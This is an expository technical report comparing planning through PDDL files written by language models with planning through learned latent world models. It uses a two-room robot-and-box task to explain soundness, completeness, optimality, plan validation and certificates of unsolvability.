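# Planning with PDDL written by language models and planning with latent world models: what each can guarantee

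## What problem do both approaches solve, and what would a guarantee be?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance which actions will turn the current state of the world into a desired one. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) dates the field's beginnings to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. The robot, Shakey, moved between places, pushed objects and unblocked doors, using plans from STRIPS, a program that the Stanford Research Institute wrote in 1971.

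A planning program needs a model of how actions change the world. People, or more recently language models, can write this model in symbols that state what each action requires and what it changes. Alternatively, a neural network can learn from video and robot recordings to predict how an action will change a scene. In both approaches, a search program tries out actions in the model and returns a sequence that reaches the goal there. Whether the sequence also reaches the goal in the real world depends on both the search and the model.

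### A robot, a box and a closed door

In a very small example task, a robot and a box are in room A, and the box must end up in room B. The door to room B is closed. The robot has one gripper, which must be empty to open the door. The correct plan is to open the door, pick up the box, move to B, and put the box down.

In Aiello and Georgievski's definition a planning problem has five parts, and the two-room task fills them in as follows.

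- A finite set of states. A state here is a combination of three facts: the robot is in A or B; the box is in A, in B or in the gripper; the door is open or closed. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations.
- An initial state: robot in A, box in A, door closed.
- A set of goal states: every state with the box in B, wherever the robot is.
- A finite set of actions: open door, pick up, move, put down.
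- A transition function *T*, the rule that gives the next state from the current state and an action. Where an action is impossible, *T* gives nothing.

Only eight of the 12 states can occur, because the robot can enter B only through an open door and no action closes the door.

| Robot | Box | Door closed | Door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | initial state | reachable |
| A | in gripper | reachable | reachable |
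| A | B | unreachable | reachable, goal |
| B | A | unreachable | reachable |
| B | in gripper | unreachable | reachable |
| B | B | unreachable | reachable, goal |

A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, where *s*₀ is the initial state, each *s*ᵢ equals *T*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ), and *s*ₙ is a goal state. If the robot picks up the box first, it stands at a closed door with a full gripper. *T* is undefined for "open door" in that state, so the robot can only put the box down again. A photograph of the room would not show that the robot needs an empty gripper to open the door, so the example is useful for comparing a written model with one learned from images.

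This simple definition assumes that the program knows the whole initial state, every action has exactly one outcome, and nothing changes unless the robot acts. Aiello and Georgievski call planning under these assumptions classical planning. Real grippers drop boxes and real doors swing shut, so other branches of the field give up some of these assumptions.

### Where the transition function comes from

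The two-room task has 13 possible transitions among its eight reachable states, so anyone could write *T* out as a list, but this quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. Aiello and Georgievski describe a logistics problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where the action "load" alone has 45 million instances.

The symbolic approach states each action once, as a general rule. A rule has a precondition, which must be true before the action can happen, and an effect, which is what the action makes true or false. For example, "open door" has the precondition that the door is closed and the gripper is empty, and the effect that the door is open. Language models now write planning models in PDDL, the standard language for such rules. In other systems, a language model writes the rules as an ordinary program. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification,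 and Verification* (2026) describes *WorldCoder*, which builds a model of its environment in Python and revises it when it doesn't match what happened.

The learned approach replaces named facts with a latent state, a list of numbers that a network produces from a camera image. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The goal is often another image. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper, describes planning as imagining how the environment would evolve under alternative actions, scoring those futures and picking the sequence with the lowest expected cost. It calls planning "the practical reason we care about world models". Some learned models predict a probability distribution over next states instead of a single state, and *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines world models in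 general this way.

A PDDL domain and a latent world model both stand in for *T* in the definition. With either one, we therefore have to ask whether the plan is correct in the model and whether the model describes the world accurately.

### What a planner can promise

Planning researchers call a planner *sound* if every plan it returns is valid in the model it searched, meaning that each action is possible when it occurs and the last state is a goal state. A sound planner with the correct two-room model might return a plan that needlessly picks the box up and puts it down before opening the door, but it will never return one that opens the door with the box in the gripper.

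Soundness can also come from a check outside the planner. The experiments in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) had language models write plans directly, then used VAL, a program that executes a plan step by step against the PDDL task, to check every plan and reject those that failed. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan that passes VAL as "guaranteed correct by its model", which means the guarantee is only relative to the PDDL task.

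A planner is *complete* if it will find a plan whenever the model contains one, given enough time and memory. A classical problem has finitely many states, so a planner can also prove that no plan exists by searching all of them. A checker like VAL can't do either. Kambhampati and colleagues propose having a language model suggest plans and outside critics test them. The critics ensure soundness, but completeness depends on whether the language model ever suggests a plan that works.

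*Optimality* means that the plan returned has the lowest total cost of any plan in the model. If every action has the same cost, one can check this by plan length. The two-room task has no plan of three steps or fewer and exactly one plan of four steps, so that plan is optimal. Many researchers don't require optimality. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* counts any valid plan as a success, which the field calls satisficing planning.

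All of these are *model-relative guarantees*, which hold in the model searched, and in the world only if the model is right. *DPOCL*, a 1994 paper on planning what to say in a conversation, already stated that soundness "does not guarantee the success of the plans it produces".

### When the promise carries over to the world

A plan that reaches the goal in the model also reaches it in the world if the model has the initial state and the goal right and gives the same next state as the world at each step of the plan. The two agree at the start, and if they agree after *i* steps and the next transition matches, they agree after *i* + 1 steps, so they agree at every step. *SkillWrapper* (2025), which presents a method for learning symbolic models of a robot's skills, uses a similar induction to show that a correct model predicts what the skills will do. The model can be wrong about transitions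 the plan doesn't use, so for the two-room plan it needs to be right about only four of 13.

Guaranteeing completeness or optimality requires much more, because both are claims about every possible plan. Suppose the real door swings open when the robot bumps into it. Then a three-step plan exists in the world (pick up, move, put down), but a planner whose model lacks that transition will return the four-step plan as the shortest, which works but isn't optimal.

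A planner's guarantees are about its model, so a slightly wrong model limits what they establish about the world. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) studies how to learn preconditions and effects from examples of actions that succeeded or failed. It describes a cautious learner that keeps as a precondition every fact that was true each time the action succeeded. If the robot has only ever picked up boxes in closed rooms, "the door is closed" becomes a precondition of picking up. The two-room task then has no plan in the model, because the robot must open the door before it lifts the box but can lift the box only while the door is closed. A complete planner will search everything and correctly report that the model contains no plan, even though one exists in the world.

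An optimistic learner adds a precondition only after a failure shows it is needed. If the robot has never tried to open the door with a full gripper, the learned rule for opening the door lacks the precondition "the gripper is empty". This adds exactly one transition to the reachable part of the model, which allows a second four-step plan: pick up, open the door, move, put down. The plan is as short as the correct one and valid in the learned model, so VAL would accept it if run against that model, but the robot would get stuck at the door.

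Aineto and Scala prove that the cautious and the optimistic model converge on the true one given enough examples, if the learner observes every fact of the state and the true rules have the form it is looking for. They call the cautious model "sound" and the optimistic one "complete". These terms can be confusing because here they describe how a model fits the world, not how a planner searches it.

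Errors in the goal cause the same problem. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) points out that a language model can weaken a goal or leave out a constraint and still produce PDDL that a planner solves. If the model wrote the goal as "the door is open", the planner would return a valid one-step plan that leaves the box in A. Sometimes the mismatch shows up only when the plan is executed. *SCOPE* (2026), a system that plans household tasks, runs its plans in a simulator after the PDDL check because some that pass the check still fail there.

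Planning with a latent world model can fail even when the model's predictions are exact. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested planners that imagine five control steps ahead and choose the actions whose imagined states come closest to a target. On sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks, it replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, so that every prediction was exact. Success was 92% when the target was five steps ahead but 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. The learned predictor reached 40% at twenty steps, so better predictions would hardly have helped at that distance. The planners failed because their score measures only nearness to the target, and progress sometimes requires a detour. For example, opening a door brings a box no nearer to the next room, so a short search that scores only nearness gives it no credit.

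Soundness requires a yes-or-no test of whether a state satisfies the goal. A PDDL goal provides such a test, even if it is the wrong goal. A distance to a target provides one only after somebody chooses a threshold and shows that states within it satisfy the goal.

### Who builds which kind of model, and why

Symbolic planning comes from the automated planning community, which grew out of work like STRIPS and compares its planners in competitions. Geffner (2018) argues for explicit models in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*. A planner can take any problem that fits the form, even one from a new domain, without training, whereas a learned function can handle new problems only if it has been trained on related ones. Geffner also favours models because they are transparent and flexible. For example, a person can read the rule for opening the door, see that the gripper condition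 is missing and add it.

The drawback is that somebody has to write the rules. Aineto and Scala call this work complicated and error-prone, and one of the main bottlenecks of the approach. Most planning algorithms also assume that the model is complete and correct, and *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) argues that this assumption may be too strong for realistic domains. These problems have led to interest in language models, which can draft rules from a plain description. The survey *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) favours having a language model write the planning model and a classical planner do the search, because language models that plan on their own lack soundness guarantees.

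Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan by themselves. That is out of date, because by late 2025 frontier models rivalled the best classical planners at finding plans. This weakens part of the original motive for an outside check, but the argument for one still holds, because a planner that is right most of the time is not sound.

Learned world models come from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and also learns to predict its surroundings. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* traces them from Dyna, an early design that mixed real and simulated experience, to MuZero, which predicts only the quantities that planning needs. Between the two, in 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a compressed model of its environment, and the PlaNet and Dreamer systems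 developed the idea further. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a latent state drops perceptual detail and keeps what matters for decisions, so planning can scale further than it could on raw observations.

A more recent group builds joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which learn to predict an encoding of what comes next without reconstructing the pixels. Yann LeCun proposed the design while at Meta. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards large language models as a dead end and has since left to build world models at the startup AMI. Recordings of robots acting are scarce but video is plentiful, so Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to add a predictor that responds to actions. With it, robot arms in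 two laboratories that had supplied no training data picked up and placed objects. Assran and colleagues also say that a model that predicts pixels has to predict details such as the position of each blade of grass, whereas an encoding can keep the path of a moving object and leave out the grass. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports 89.7% success on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPA planners.

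A latent world model doesn't require anyone to name the relevant facts in advance, but nobody can look up which facts its encoding kept. Fung and colleagues, who favour this approach, concede that its usefulness depends on how well the encoding captures the causal structure of the task. In the two-room task, a latent state that recorded the box's position to the millimetre but lost track of whether the door was open would be worse than three plain facts. Fung and colleagues also expect planning over longer periods to use symbols, language or some other abstraction, with transitions such as "the drawer is open", because this makes the search much smaller.

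## How does a language model turn a description into a plan through PDDL?

A PDDL task consists of two text files. The domain file contains what all problems of one kind share: the object types, the *predicates* (templates for facts, such as "the robot is in room ?r") and the actions. The problem file contains the objects, initial state and goal of one problem. Drew McDermott and colleagues designed the format in 1998 so that every planner in the first International Planning Competition could read the same problems.

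A language model translates a description in ordinary language into one or both PDDL files. A parser then checks the files, and a classical planner uses them to search for a plan. If either program reports an error, the model repairs the files and the process runs again.

### The two-room task in PDDL

Suppose a user writes: "A robot with one gripper is in room A with a box. The door to room B is closed. Bring the box to room B." This domain file fits the task:

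```
(define (domain two-rooms)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types room box)
  (:predicates
    (robot-at ?r - room)  (box-at ?b - box ?r - room)
    (holding ?b - box)    (gripper-empty)
    (door-closed)         (door-open)
    (connected ?x ?y - room))

  (:action open-door
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (and (door-closed) (gripper-empty))
    :effect (and (door-open) (not (door-closed))))

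  (:action pick-up
    :parameters (?b - box ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (box-at ?b ?r) (gripper-empty))
    :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (box-at ?b ?r))
                 (not (gripper-empty))))

  (:action move
    :parameters (?from ?to - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (connected ?from ?to) (door-open))
    :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))

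  (:action put-down
    :parameters (?b - box ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (holding ?b))
    :effect (and (box-at ?b ?r) (gripper-empty) (not (holding ?b)))))
```

A name with a question mark is a variable, and "?r - room" means that only a room can fill it. The word "not" in an effect makes a fact false. The problem file is shorter:

```
(define (problem bring-the-box)
  (:domain two-rooms)
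  (:objects a b - room  box1 - box)
  (:init (robot-at a) (box-at box1 a) (gripper-empty) (door-closed)
         (connected a b) (connected b a))
  (:goal (box-at box1 b)))
```

Any fact missing from the initial state counts as false, so the problem file can omit that the door isn't open. The user never mentioned that the robot needs an empty gripper to open the door, so a model that writes the domain file has to supply that condition.

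### From the files to a plan

The parser checks only the form of the files. If the model wrote `(box-at a box1)`, the parser would report that the first argument is a room but should be a box. It wouldn't report a missing precondition, because the file is well-formed PDDL without it.

The planner then *grounds* the actions, which means filling their variables with objects in every possible way. The two-room actions have nine groundings: one for `open-door`, two each for `pick-up` and `put-down`, and four for `move`. Two of the moves go from a room to itself, and the planner can discard them because no `connected` fact allows them. The remaining seven groundings produce the 13 transitions of the task. Each extra variable multiplies the number of groundings. The logistics problem in the previous section has so many instances of "load" because each one names a truck, a container and a location.

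A state is the set of facts that are true. A grounded action is possible in state *s* if *s* contains all its preconditions, and it leads to the state

*s*′ = (*s* \ *del*) ∪ *add*

where *del* is the set of facts that the action makes false and *add* is the set that it makes true. Once the robot has opened the door, the state is as follows, leaving aside the two `connected` facts, which never change:

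{robot-at a, box-at box1 a, gripper-empty, door-open}

The action `pick-up box1 a` removes `box-at box1 a` and `gripper-empty` and adds `holding box1`, which gives

{robot-at a, holding box1, door-open}

The robot's position and the open door carry over because no effect of the action mentions them.

Most of the systems described below search with Fast Downward, which first rewrites the task in a more compact form. Helmert (2011), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, gives an example with two parcels, three cars and a truck. Describing it with true-or-false facts takes 35 of them. Because each parcel or vehicle can be in only one place at a time, six variables, one for each position, can replace those facts. This cuts the number of combinations from 2³⁵, about 34 billion, to 11,616.

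The planner then searches forward from the initial state and gives priority to states that look close to the goal. Helmert's version estimates the distance by solving small subproblems, each about one variable and the variables it depends on. Where the dependencies form a cycle, it ignores some preconditions. The two-room task has such a cycle because moving the box depends on the robot's position, moving the robot depends on the door, and opening the door depends on whether the box is in the gripper.

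For the two-room task, the planner returns `open-door`, `pick-up box1 a`, `move a b`, `put-down box1 b`. VAL can check this plan against the files. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) writes the check as *V*(*D*, *P*, *ρ*), where *D* is the domain file, *P* the problem file and *ρ* the plan. The check doesn't take the user's description as input, so it can't detect files that describe a different task from the one the user described.

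The information the model has for repair depends on where the process stopped. After a parsing error, it gets the parser's message. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu found that models repaired more files when these messages were specific and the prompt numbered every line of PDDL. If the files parse but the planner finds no plan, the planner's output can still help. For example, it may show which actions the planner dropped as impossible. Suppose the model forgot `(connected a b)`. The planner would drop `move a b`, which would point to the missing fact. If the model forgot `(connected b a)` instead, the planner would still find the right plan, and no error message would appear.

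### Why the model translates and a planner searches

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argued that writing PDDL is a kind of machine translation, which language models did well, although they planned badly at the time. It treated a classical planner like a calculator, which people give to a model instead of training it on every sum.

Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues made a related argument in the same year in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*. They argued that a language model can draw what each action requires and changes from its training text, but that finding the right order of actions takes search. In their test on household tasks, GPT-4 succeeded on 15% when it planned alone. When VAL reported the faults in each plan and GPT-4 could try again, up to eight times, it reached 48%, and it often got stuck repeating the same wrong plan.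 Fast Downward reached 95% using a domain file that GPT-4 had written. That figure slightly overstates the pipeline's performance, because people had corrected the domain file first and the researchers supplied the initial states.

Poor planning by language models is now a weaker reason to use a separate planner. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Gemini 3.1 Pro received correct domain and problem files and solved 245 of 360 tasks, while the best classical planner solved 234. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found that the benefit of using a planner depends on the model. On one set of logistics problems, GPT-5.4 solved 49% when it planned directly from the description and 100% when it wrote PDDL for a planner. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% either way.

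Even when a language model plans well, it is still useful to have it write PDDL for a separate planner, because the planner is sound and people can read the rules. Guan and colleagues add that a person corrects a domain file once, whereas a model that plans directly may repeat its mistake in a slightly different task.

Planning through PDDL also had disadvantages. An instruction such as "heat the potato first before mashing it" is awkward to express in PDDL, because the domain needs extra predicates to record what has already happened. GPT-4's own plans always followed the order the user asked for, even when they failed for other reasons. The classical planner also sometimes did odd things, such as putting a knife on a toaster, because nothing in the domain file discouraged them. GPT-4 rarely did such things.

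### What the model receives and what it must invent

Writing a PDDL file from a description is translation only if the description contains everything the file needs. This was nearly true of LLM+P (April 2023), in which a human expert wrote the domain file and GPT-4 wrote only the problem file. GPT-4 also received one worked example, a description from the same domain with its matching problem file.

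When Liu, Jiang and colleagues left out the example and asked GPT-4 to encode a stack of blocks, the model wrote `(empty)` for the robot's empty arm instead of the correct predicate, `(arm-empty)`. It also left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table. The prompt they published for this case doesn't include the domain file, so it doesn't give the model the predicate names. The pipeline solved no task in any of seven domains without the example, but with it the planner found valid plans for at least 85% of the tasks in five of them. Even with the example, it solved none of the tasks about painting floor tiles, because GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles are neighbours, the same kind of omission as leaving out `(connected a b)`. Some recent work still divides the task between a language model and a planner. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*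 (2026), the model writes problem files for an existing domain and corrects them using errors from the planner.

Guan and colleagues had the model write the actions as well. GPT-4 received a paragraph about the robot and its surroundings, the types of object, and a short description of each action. It invented the predicates and used them to write preconditions and effects. It wrote one action at a time and added each new predicate, with an English explanation, to a list it could use for later actions. Then it went through all the actions again with the full list. This second pass helps in the two-room task. If the model writes `open-door` first, it has no predicate for the gripper yet. It will probably invent `gripper-empty` when it reaches `pick-up`, and it can add that condition to `open-door` on the second pass.

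GPT-4 made 59 errors across 41 actions in three domains. VAL could find the three syntax errors, but people had to find the 56 factual ones, such as a rule that let the robot pick up an object with other things stacked on it. So that people who don't know PDDL could do this, GPT-4 translated its rules back into English and turned their comments into corrections. One comment, for example, pointed out that food can't be picked up once the robot has mashed it. GPT-4 fixed all 56 factual errors after 59 comments.

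In their survey, Tantakoun and colleagues conclude that domain files are harder to write than problem files. A possible reason comes from their later benchmark, where models made more mistakes in preconditions than in effects, probably because people usually describe what an action does but not what it requires. For example, the two-room description leaves out the gripper condition.

By May 2024, a few sentences could be enough input. *NL2Plan* (Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp, 2024) used GPT-4 to list the types of object, arrange them in a hierarchy, list the actions in words, write each action in PDDL, and finally write the problem file. After each step, a person or a second copy of the model could suggest changes once. The model had to decide even which actions exist, which made the task harder. In a test domain about swapping nodes in a graph, the system solved one of three tasks. It solved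 all three when the user's text also asked for each swap to consist of two actions, "remove" and "add".

Another way to get a better domain file is to write several and choose. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models*, did this without any further training. Their input was either a description of the domain or a finished problem file, from which the model had to infer the missing domain. The model wrote eight candidate files, and the method scored each one by

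*S* = Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ)

where *p*(*w*ₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the *t*-th token (piece of text) in the file. The method kept the highest-scoring candidates. One call to the model then criticised the file and another rewrote it, for five rounds. With this method a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, raised its success rate on descriptions from 22% to 85%.

Success here meant only that the file passed a PDDL validator. The score *S* measures how probable the text is, not whether the rules are true, and the criticism came from the same kind of model that wrote the draft. In a domain about changing tyres, one correction that Yu and colleagues present as a success leaves out part of the action's description. The description of "fetch" states that the agent ends up holding the object and that the object is no longer in its container. The corrected rule takes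 the object out of the container but never puts it in the agent's hand. A validator accepts this rule because it is well-formed.

Since late 2025, some systems have let the model decide what to repair next. In the system of La Malfa and colleagues, a model called the orchestrator writes a structured summary of the task, then both PDDL files. After reading VAL's log, it chooses a helper, which is another call to a language model. One helper repairs syntax and another adapts the files to a particular planner. The orchestrator can also write instructions for a new helper when none of the existing ones fits. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) gives the model tools to create, read and edit the files. Its input descriptions name the actions but include no predicates, preconditions or effects.

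The quality of these repairs depends on the feedback. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) compares repairs based on one randomly chosen feedback message with repairs found by searching over many possible messages. Some messages come from plans and others from *landmarks*, facts that every plan must make true at some point. In the two-room task, `door-open` is a landmark.

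*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) also starts from brief action descriptions without preconditions or effects. To help the model create predicates, a language parser extracts relations such as (robot, equip, gripper) from the text, and two databases of word meanings, WordNet and VerbNet, add detail. The model first repairs each action separately and then the whole domain. Repair ends as soon as at least one planner finds a plan for a single practice problem, which can leave errors in the domain. For example, if `open-door` lacked the gripper condition, the planner would still find a plan for the two-room task, and repair would stop without adding the condition.

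### One domain file for many problems

A domain file contains no particular boxes or rooms, so it can serve many problems. If the two-room robot has three boxes to carry tomorrow, the model only has to write a new problem file with three boxes and a new goal. Gestrin and colleagues estimate that reusing the domain file cuts tokens to about 14% of what a new domain needs, because most of the tokens go to writing the actions. Liu, Kong and colleagues build each domain using one problem and test it, unchanged, on ten others.

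A domain file that works for one problem may still fail on the next. GPT-4, used within NL2Plan, wrote a tyre-changing domain file that solved the easy task. But the file required a jack for lowering the car, when lowering the car should have given the jack back. The easy task never used that action, so the error had no effect until a harder task did. For the harder tasks in two domains, Gestrin and colleagues also had to add types, predicates and actions by hand.

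The two-room domain has a limit of this kind. The fact `door-open` doesn't refer to any particular door, so in a house with three rooms and two doors, opening one door would open both. To fix this, the domain would need a type for doors and a predicate such as `(open ?d - door)`. Every problem file would then have to list the doors and the rooms each one joins.

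## What does a classical planner guarantee, and where does the guarantee stop?

Planners that search for a lowest-cost plan come with three claims: every plan they return is correct, no plan has a lower cost, and any task they report as unsolvable has no plan. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert et al., 2025) argues that users shouldn't accept these claims blindly. Each claim has a short proof for an idealised search, but real planners are large programs with bugs and time limits. The claims also apply only to the task as described in the PDDL files, and that description may be wrong.

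### Why a systematic search finds a plan if one exists

A forward search keeps a list of states it has found but not yet explored. At first the list holds only the initial state. The search repeatedly takes a state off the list and stops if that state is a goal. Otherwise it applies every possible action and adds each resulting state to the list, unless it has already found that state. For each new state, it records the action that led there and the state before it.

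Soundness follows from these records. The recorded actions connect every state on the list to the initial state, and the search adds an action only after checking its preconditions. When the search stops at a goal state, the actions leading to it therefore form a valid plan.

To prove completeness, suppose that a plan exists and passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, but that the list becomes empty before the search meets any goal state. The search explored *s*₀ first. Whenever it explored *s*ᵢ, it either added *s*ᵢ₊₁ to the list or had already met it, and since the list is now empty, it has explored *s*ᵢ₊₁ too. So it took *s*ₙ off the list. But *s*ₙ is a goal state, and the search would have stopped there. An empty list therefore proves that no plan exists. If there is no plan, the list eventually becomes empty, because the search never adds a state twice and there are finitely many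 states.

In the two-room task, a search that always takes the oldest state off the list explores six of the eight reachable states before it comes to a goal state, and returns the four-step plan. The task is unsolvable under the cautiously learned model from the first section, in which the robot can pick up the box only while the door is closed. The search finds four states, because the robot can either lift the box and put it down again, or open the door and walk back and forth without the box. The list is then empty, and the search ends without a plan.

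Neither argument depends on the order in which the search takes states off the list. A *heuristic* is a formula that estimates how far a state is from the goal, so the worst a bad one can do is slow the search. But a planner that drops unpromising states to save memory is still sound and no longer complete.

### Why A* returns a cheapest plan

A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968, always takes the state with the lowest value of

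*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

where *g*(*s*) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far to *s*, and *h*(*s*) is the heuristic's estimate of the cost still to come. If A* finds a cheaper route to a state it already knows, it puts that state back on the list. The heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the remaining cost.

Suppose the cheapest plan costs *C*\*, but A* is about to return a plan with a higher cost, *C*. Let *s* be the first state along the cheapest plan that A* has not yet explored at its lowest possible cost. A* has explored the state before *s* at its lowest cost, so *s* is on the list. Since *h*(*s*) is no more than the true remaining cost, *f*(*s*) is at most *C*\*. The goal state that A* is about to take has *h* = 0, so its *f* is *C*, which is larger. A* would therefore have taken *s* first, so it can't return a plan that costs more than the cheapest one.

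Dold and colleagues use the admissible heuristic *h*ᵐᵃˣ as an example. It assumes that actions never make a fact false, and that making several facts true takes only as many steps as the hardest one. Both simplifications can only lower the estimate. At the start of the two-room task, *h*ᵐᵃˣ estimates one step for `door-open`, one for `holding box1`, and two for `robot-at b`, because the door must open first. Putting the box down in B requires both `robot-at b` and `holding box1`, so the estimate for the goal is one more than the larger of their estimates, or three steps, while the goal actually takes four.

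| State that A* takes off the list | *g* | *h*ᵐᵃˣ | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial state | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| door open, robot and box in A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| door open, robot in A holding the box | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| door open, robot in B holding the box | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| door open, robot and box in B (goal) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Two states remain on the list when A* stops. In one, the robot has picked up the box before opening the door, and in the other, it has walked to B without the box. Both have *f* = 5, so any plan through either state must take more than four steps.

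An estimate can be very informative without being admissible. The heuristic *h*ᵃᵈᵈ adds up the costs of the preconditions instead of taking the largest. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that it ranks tasks by the length of their shortest plan better than a neural network they had built for the purpose, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 over three domains. But if the two-room goal also required the robot to end up in B, *h*ᵃᵈᵈ would estimate six steps, because it counts the door and the move twice, although the same four-step plan would still reach the goal. A* with *h*ᵃᵈᵈ would therefore return valid plans, but not always optimal ones.

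### Checking a plan, and checking the checker

A reader can validate the four-step plan without searching. Each row of the table below starts from the state that the previous row produced. The table leaves out the two `connected` facts.

| Action | Preconditions, all true | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | robot-at a, box-at box1 a, gripper-empty, door-closed |
| open-door | door-closed, gripper-empty | robot-at a, box-at box1 a, gripper-empty, door-open |
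| pick-up box1 a | robot-at a, box-at box1 a, gripper-empty | robot-at a, holding box1, door-open |
| move a b | robot-at a, connected a b, door-open | robot-at b, holding box1, door-open |
| put-down box1 b | robot-at b, holding box1 | robot-at b, box-at box1 b, gripper-empty, door-open |

The last state contains the goal, `box-at box1 b`, so the plan is valid. The check took ten look-ups for preconditions and one for the goal. If the first two actions were swapped, VAL would report that the second step fails because its precondition `gripper-empty` is not met.

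Validation protects users from errors in the planner, however complicated it is, because VAL checks only the plan and the files. VAL could have errors of its own. One safeguard is a second, independently written validator, such as Patrik Haslum's INVAL. A stronger one is a validator that has been proved correct. Abdulaziz and Lammich published one for classical planning in 2018. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) does the same for plans whose actions take time. It defines the meaning of that part of PDDL in the logic of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, derives a validation algorithm from the definition, and proves that the algorithm implements it.

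The main thing left to trust is the written definition of what PDDL means, and that isn't trivial either. Abdulaziz and Koller point out that PDDL's "either" construct, for objects that may belong to one of several types, can be read in more than one way, so two correct validators could disagree about a file that uses it.

### Checking a claim that no plan exists

VAL can check a plan by running it, but it has nothing to run when a planner reports that no plan exists. That report could be wrong if a bug made the planner overlook a state. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert therefore introduced certificates of unsolvability in 2017 and 2018. The planner writes out a proof while it searches, and a much simpler program checks the proof. According to Dold and colleagues, these certificates work for very different planning algorithms.

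Dold and colleagues base their own certificates on an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no action can make false. For the cautiously learned model, one such invariant is "The box is in A, or the robot stands in A holding it and the door is closed." It is true at the start. While the box is in A, the only action that changes its place is picking it up, which in this model requires a closed door. While the robot holds the box behind the closed door, it can't open the door or leave, so it can only put the box back. No state with the box in B satisfies the invariant, so no plan exists. If there were a hundred more boxes in room A, the search would have to go through 104 states instead of four, but the same invariant would still prove that no plan exists.

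The same idea can prove that a plan is the cheapest. Here the invariant ties each state to a minimum cost.

| State in the correct two-room model | Steps needed, at least |
|---|---|
| door closed, robot in A, box in A or in the gripper | 0 |
| door open, box in A | 1 |
| door open, robot in A holding the box | 2 |
| door open, robot in B holding the box | 3 |
| door open, box in B | 4 |

A reader can check the table by confirming that the initial state has the value 0, every goal state has the value 4, and none of the 13 transitions raises the value by more than one or leads to a state outside the table. If these conditions hold, any plan must have at least four steps.

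Dold and colleagues express such invariants as inequalities over true-or-false variables, which VeriPB, an existing formally verified checker, can process. They show that A* can write the proof as it runs with only a constant-factor slowdown, at least with *h*ᵐᵃˣ or with heuristics that look up distances in a simplified version of the task. The proof can still be very long, because A* adds at least one line for every state it explores. The annual competition for logic solvers has required certificates of this kind for years, but they are recent in planning. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends certification to tasks whose actions have durations.

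The proof usually doesn't cover grounding. The certificates of Dold and colleagues start from a list of grounded actions, so they would not catch a grounding error. Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) call this a "trust gap" in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*. They closed it for a family of logic solvers, with a grounder that logs each step and a separate program that checks the log.

Planners have a similar problem. If a bug made the grounder drop `move a b`, the grounded two-room task would have no plan, and the search would report this and a certificate would confirm it. An error that allows invalid plans, such as a missing precondition, does less harm because VAL checks the resulting plan against the original files.

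### Complete, but not necessarily in time

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for tasks with simple preconditions and effects like those in this report. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the input, however long the program runs. "Complete" means that every problem in this class can be translated efficiently into a planning task. A planner that was fast on all tasks could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, including every problem in NP, which few researchers expect to be possible.

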